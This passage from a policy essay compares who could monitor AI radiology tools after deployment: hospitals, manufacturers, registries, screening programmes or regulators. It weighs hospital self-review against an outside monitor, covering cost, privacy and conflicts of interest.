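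The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing new approaches to regulation. This phase will focus on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), and could be a good place to test whether a regulator can receive disagreement data automatically. For now, a department that finds a fault must still use the existing reporting routes. The government's acceptance of continuous monitoring does not commit it to building the College's single system.

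### Who can check what

No institution combines good access to patient outcomes with independence, low cost and the power to act. The ratings below are judgements based on each institution's usual role.

| Institution | Access to outcomes | Independence | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Good, except for patients who go elsewhere | Low, because it judges its own staff and purchases | High in staff time, and each hospital repeats the work | Can suspend a tool or retrain staff the same day |
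| Manufacturer | Poor, unless hospitals send diagnoses | Lowest on its own product | The company pays, then probably passes it on | Can correct the software everywhere |
| Professional registry | Poor, if it collects only reports | Independent of vendors, less so of radiologists | Moderate, because sites share it | Can inform and compare, but not compel |
| Accreditor | Moderate, if inspectors ask for follow-up | Moderate, because hospitals pay for accreditation | High for each visit | Can withhold accreditation |
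| Screening programme | Best for cancer | Moderate, because it also wants the programme to succeed | High, but much of the system already exists | Can change how its centres read images |
| Regulator | Poor, because it mostly receives incident reports | High, with some pressure from industry and government | Public money and fees | Strongest over products, weak over a radiologist's decisions |

Breast screening is the best existing model for checking who was right, because programmes invite the same women back and many can trace cancers diagnosed between visits. This let Warren and colleagues count the cancers that arbitrators in London had dismissed. That follow-up took up to 39 months, so screening programmes also need a measure such as the recall rate to catch faults in the meantime.

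Federal rules require every US mammography facility to follow up its positive mammograms, compare biopsy results with the radiologist's reading, and review the data at least once a year. Inspectors check compliance, and a facility cannot lawfully operate without a certificate. The rules do not require the audit to include AI output, but a facility could add it. The audit would then show how often the software had flagged a cancer that the radiologist cleared, among the cancers the facility later learned about.

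Nobody runs a comparable programme for lung clots or brain bleeds. Patients arrive as emergencies, and many leave for another hospital. A monitor could still collect partial outcomes within 30 days, such as a repeat scan, an operation, a new prescription for blood thinners or a death. Each of these outcomes is ambiguous on its own, as the repeat scans studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues showed, so specialists would also have to reread the images.

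### The case for letting the profession monitor itself

Hospitals can review disagreements quickly because they already hold the images and have radiologists who understand them. A hospital reviewer can find out within minutes that an apparently missed clot was an artefact caused by the patient breathing, whereas an outside body might wait weeks for the scan. The hospital can also switch off a failing tool the same day. A regulator would need evidence from more than one case before restricting a product that helps patients elsewhere.

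Another argument is that radiologists may discuss a rejected AI flag openly with colleagues but choose their words more carefully if the record goes to an inspector. The earlier concern about courts obtaining quality logs applies here too. The trade body techUK reports in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that its members see a "climate of fear" around unclear liability, so developers may be no more forthcoming than doctors.

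Outsiders cannot tell a hospital with few errors from one that does not look for them. In December 2025, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed whether healthcare providers are able to monitor AI, according to its *Summary minutes*. A department with too few radiologists to read its scans is unlikely to spend many hours rereading them, and it will record the fewest errors in the months when it was too busy to check.

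Professional bodies have interests of their own. The American College of Radiology represents radiologists, wrote the practice parameter, recognises hospitals that follow it, and runs the registry. Treating the radiologist's report as correct suits its members, because when the radiologist is wrong and the software is right, the error is counted against the software. But the report is also the only answer that every hospital can easily supply, and the College does not claim that the registry settles who was right. Publishing a yearly sample of cases in which independent reviewers check both the radiologist and the software would largely answer the criticism.

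### The case for an outside monitor

An outside monitor can detect faults that are too rare for one hospital to recognise. Suppose an update causes a dangerous miss in one scan out of 10,000. A hospital that processes 5,000 scans a year would see about one such case every two years and probably treat it as bad luck. If 171 hospitals of that size pooled their data, they would have about 85 cases a year. The monitor would still have to recognise these cases, and concordance between the AI and the radiologists would not reveal them if the radiologists missed them too.

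Independent oversight is valuable even when everyone is honest, because hospital committees have conflicts of interest and vendors have reasons to blame the scanner. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) accepts that no single organisation can manage the risks of AI, and it wants patients and professionals to have easy ways to raise concerns. A patient who suspects that a hospital ignored a correct AI flag should not have to rely on that hospital alone for an answer.

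Hospitals could reasonably object that they have no time to file more reports. Automatic data collection would address much of this objection if it replaced existing forms instead of adding to them. Rereading scans is harder to automate, but it need not take many hours. If an outside reviewer checked 50 disagreements and 50 agreements a year from each of 171 facilities, at five minutes each, the work would take about 1,425 hours in total. That is less than one full-time radiologist works in a year, not counting the time needed to retrieve scans and trace outcomes. A sample of 100 would not measure any one hospital's performance precisely, but it could reveal a hospital that was rejecting many real bleeds.

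Privacy is a more difficult objection because the most useful data are the most revealing. A monitor can calculate a concordance rate from anonymous AI results and reports, but someone has to link records to learn whether a patient had a stroke at another hospital a week later. The hospital could link them and send only the result, but then the monitor would have to trust the hospital's work. Alternatively, each patient could be given a code, with a separate trusted body holding the key and the monitor inspecting a few full records under supervision. This costs more and would need a clear legal basis, but it lets an outsider verify the figures without collecting every patient's file.

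Outside monitors have conflicts of interest too. The MHRA has to protect patients while serving an official ambition to make Britain the "fastest and safest" place to regulate medical AI, and the FDA receives part of its device budget from industry fees. Private monitors have a commercial interest in more monitoring. When the Commission recommended continuous monitoring, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, which makes a monitoring platform, called the emphasis "exactly right". He may well be correct, but a hospital should not let the company that sells the platform decide alone what counts as a fault.

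The monitor also needs someone to act on its findings. If the software is at fault, the monitor can send its evidence to the manufacturer and the regulator. If a hospital's reviewers are dismissing real bleeds, the evidence has to go to the hospital's managers, because a device regulator has little authority over the reviewers. If the managers do nothing, it has to go to the body that accredits or inspects the hospital. Whoever sets up the monitor should settle these routes, and a deadline for a reply, before the first report arrives.
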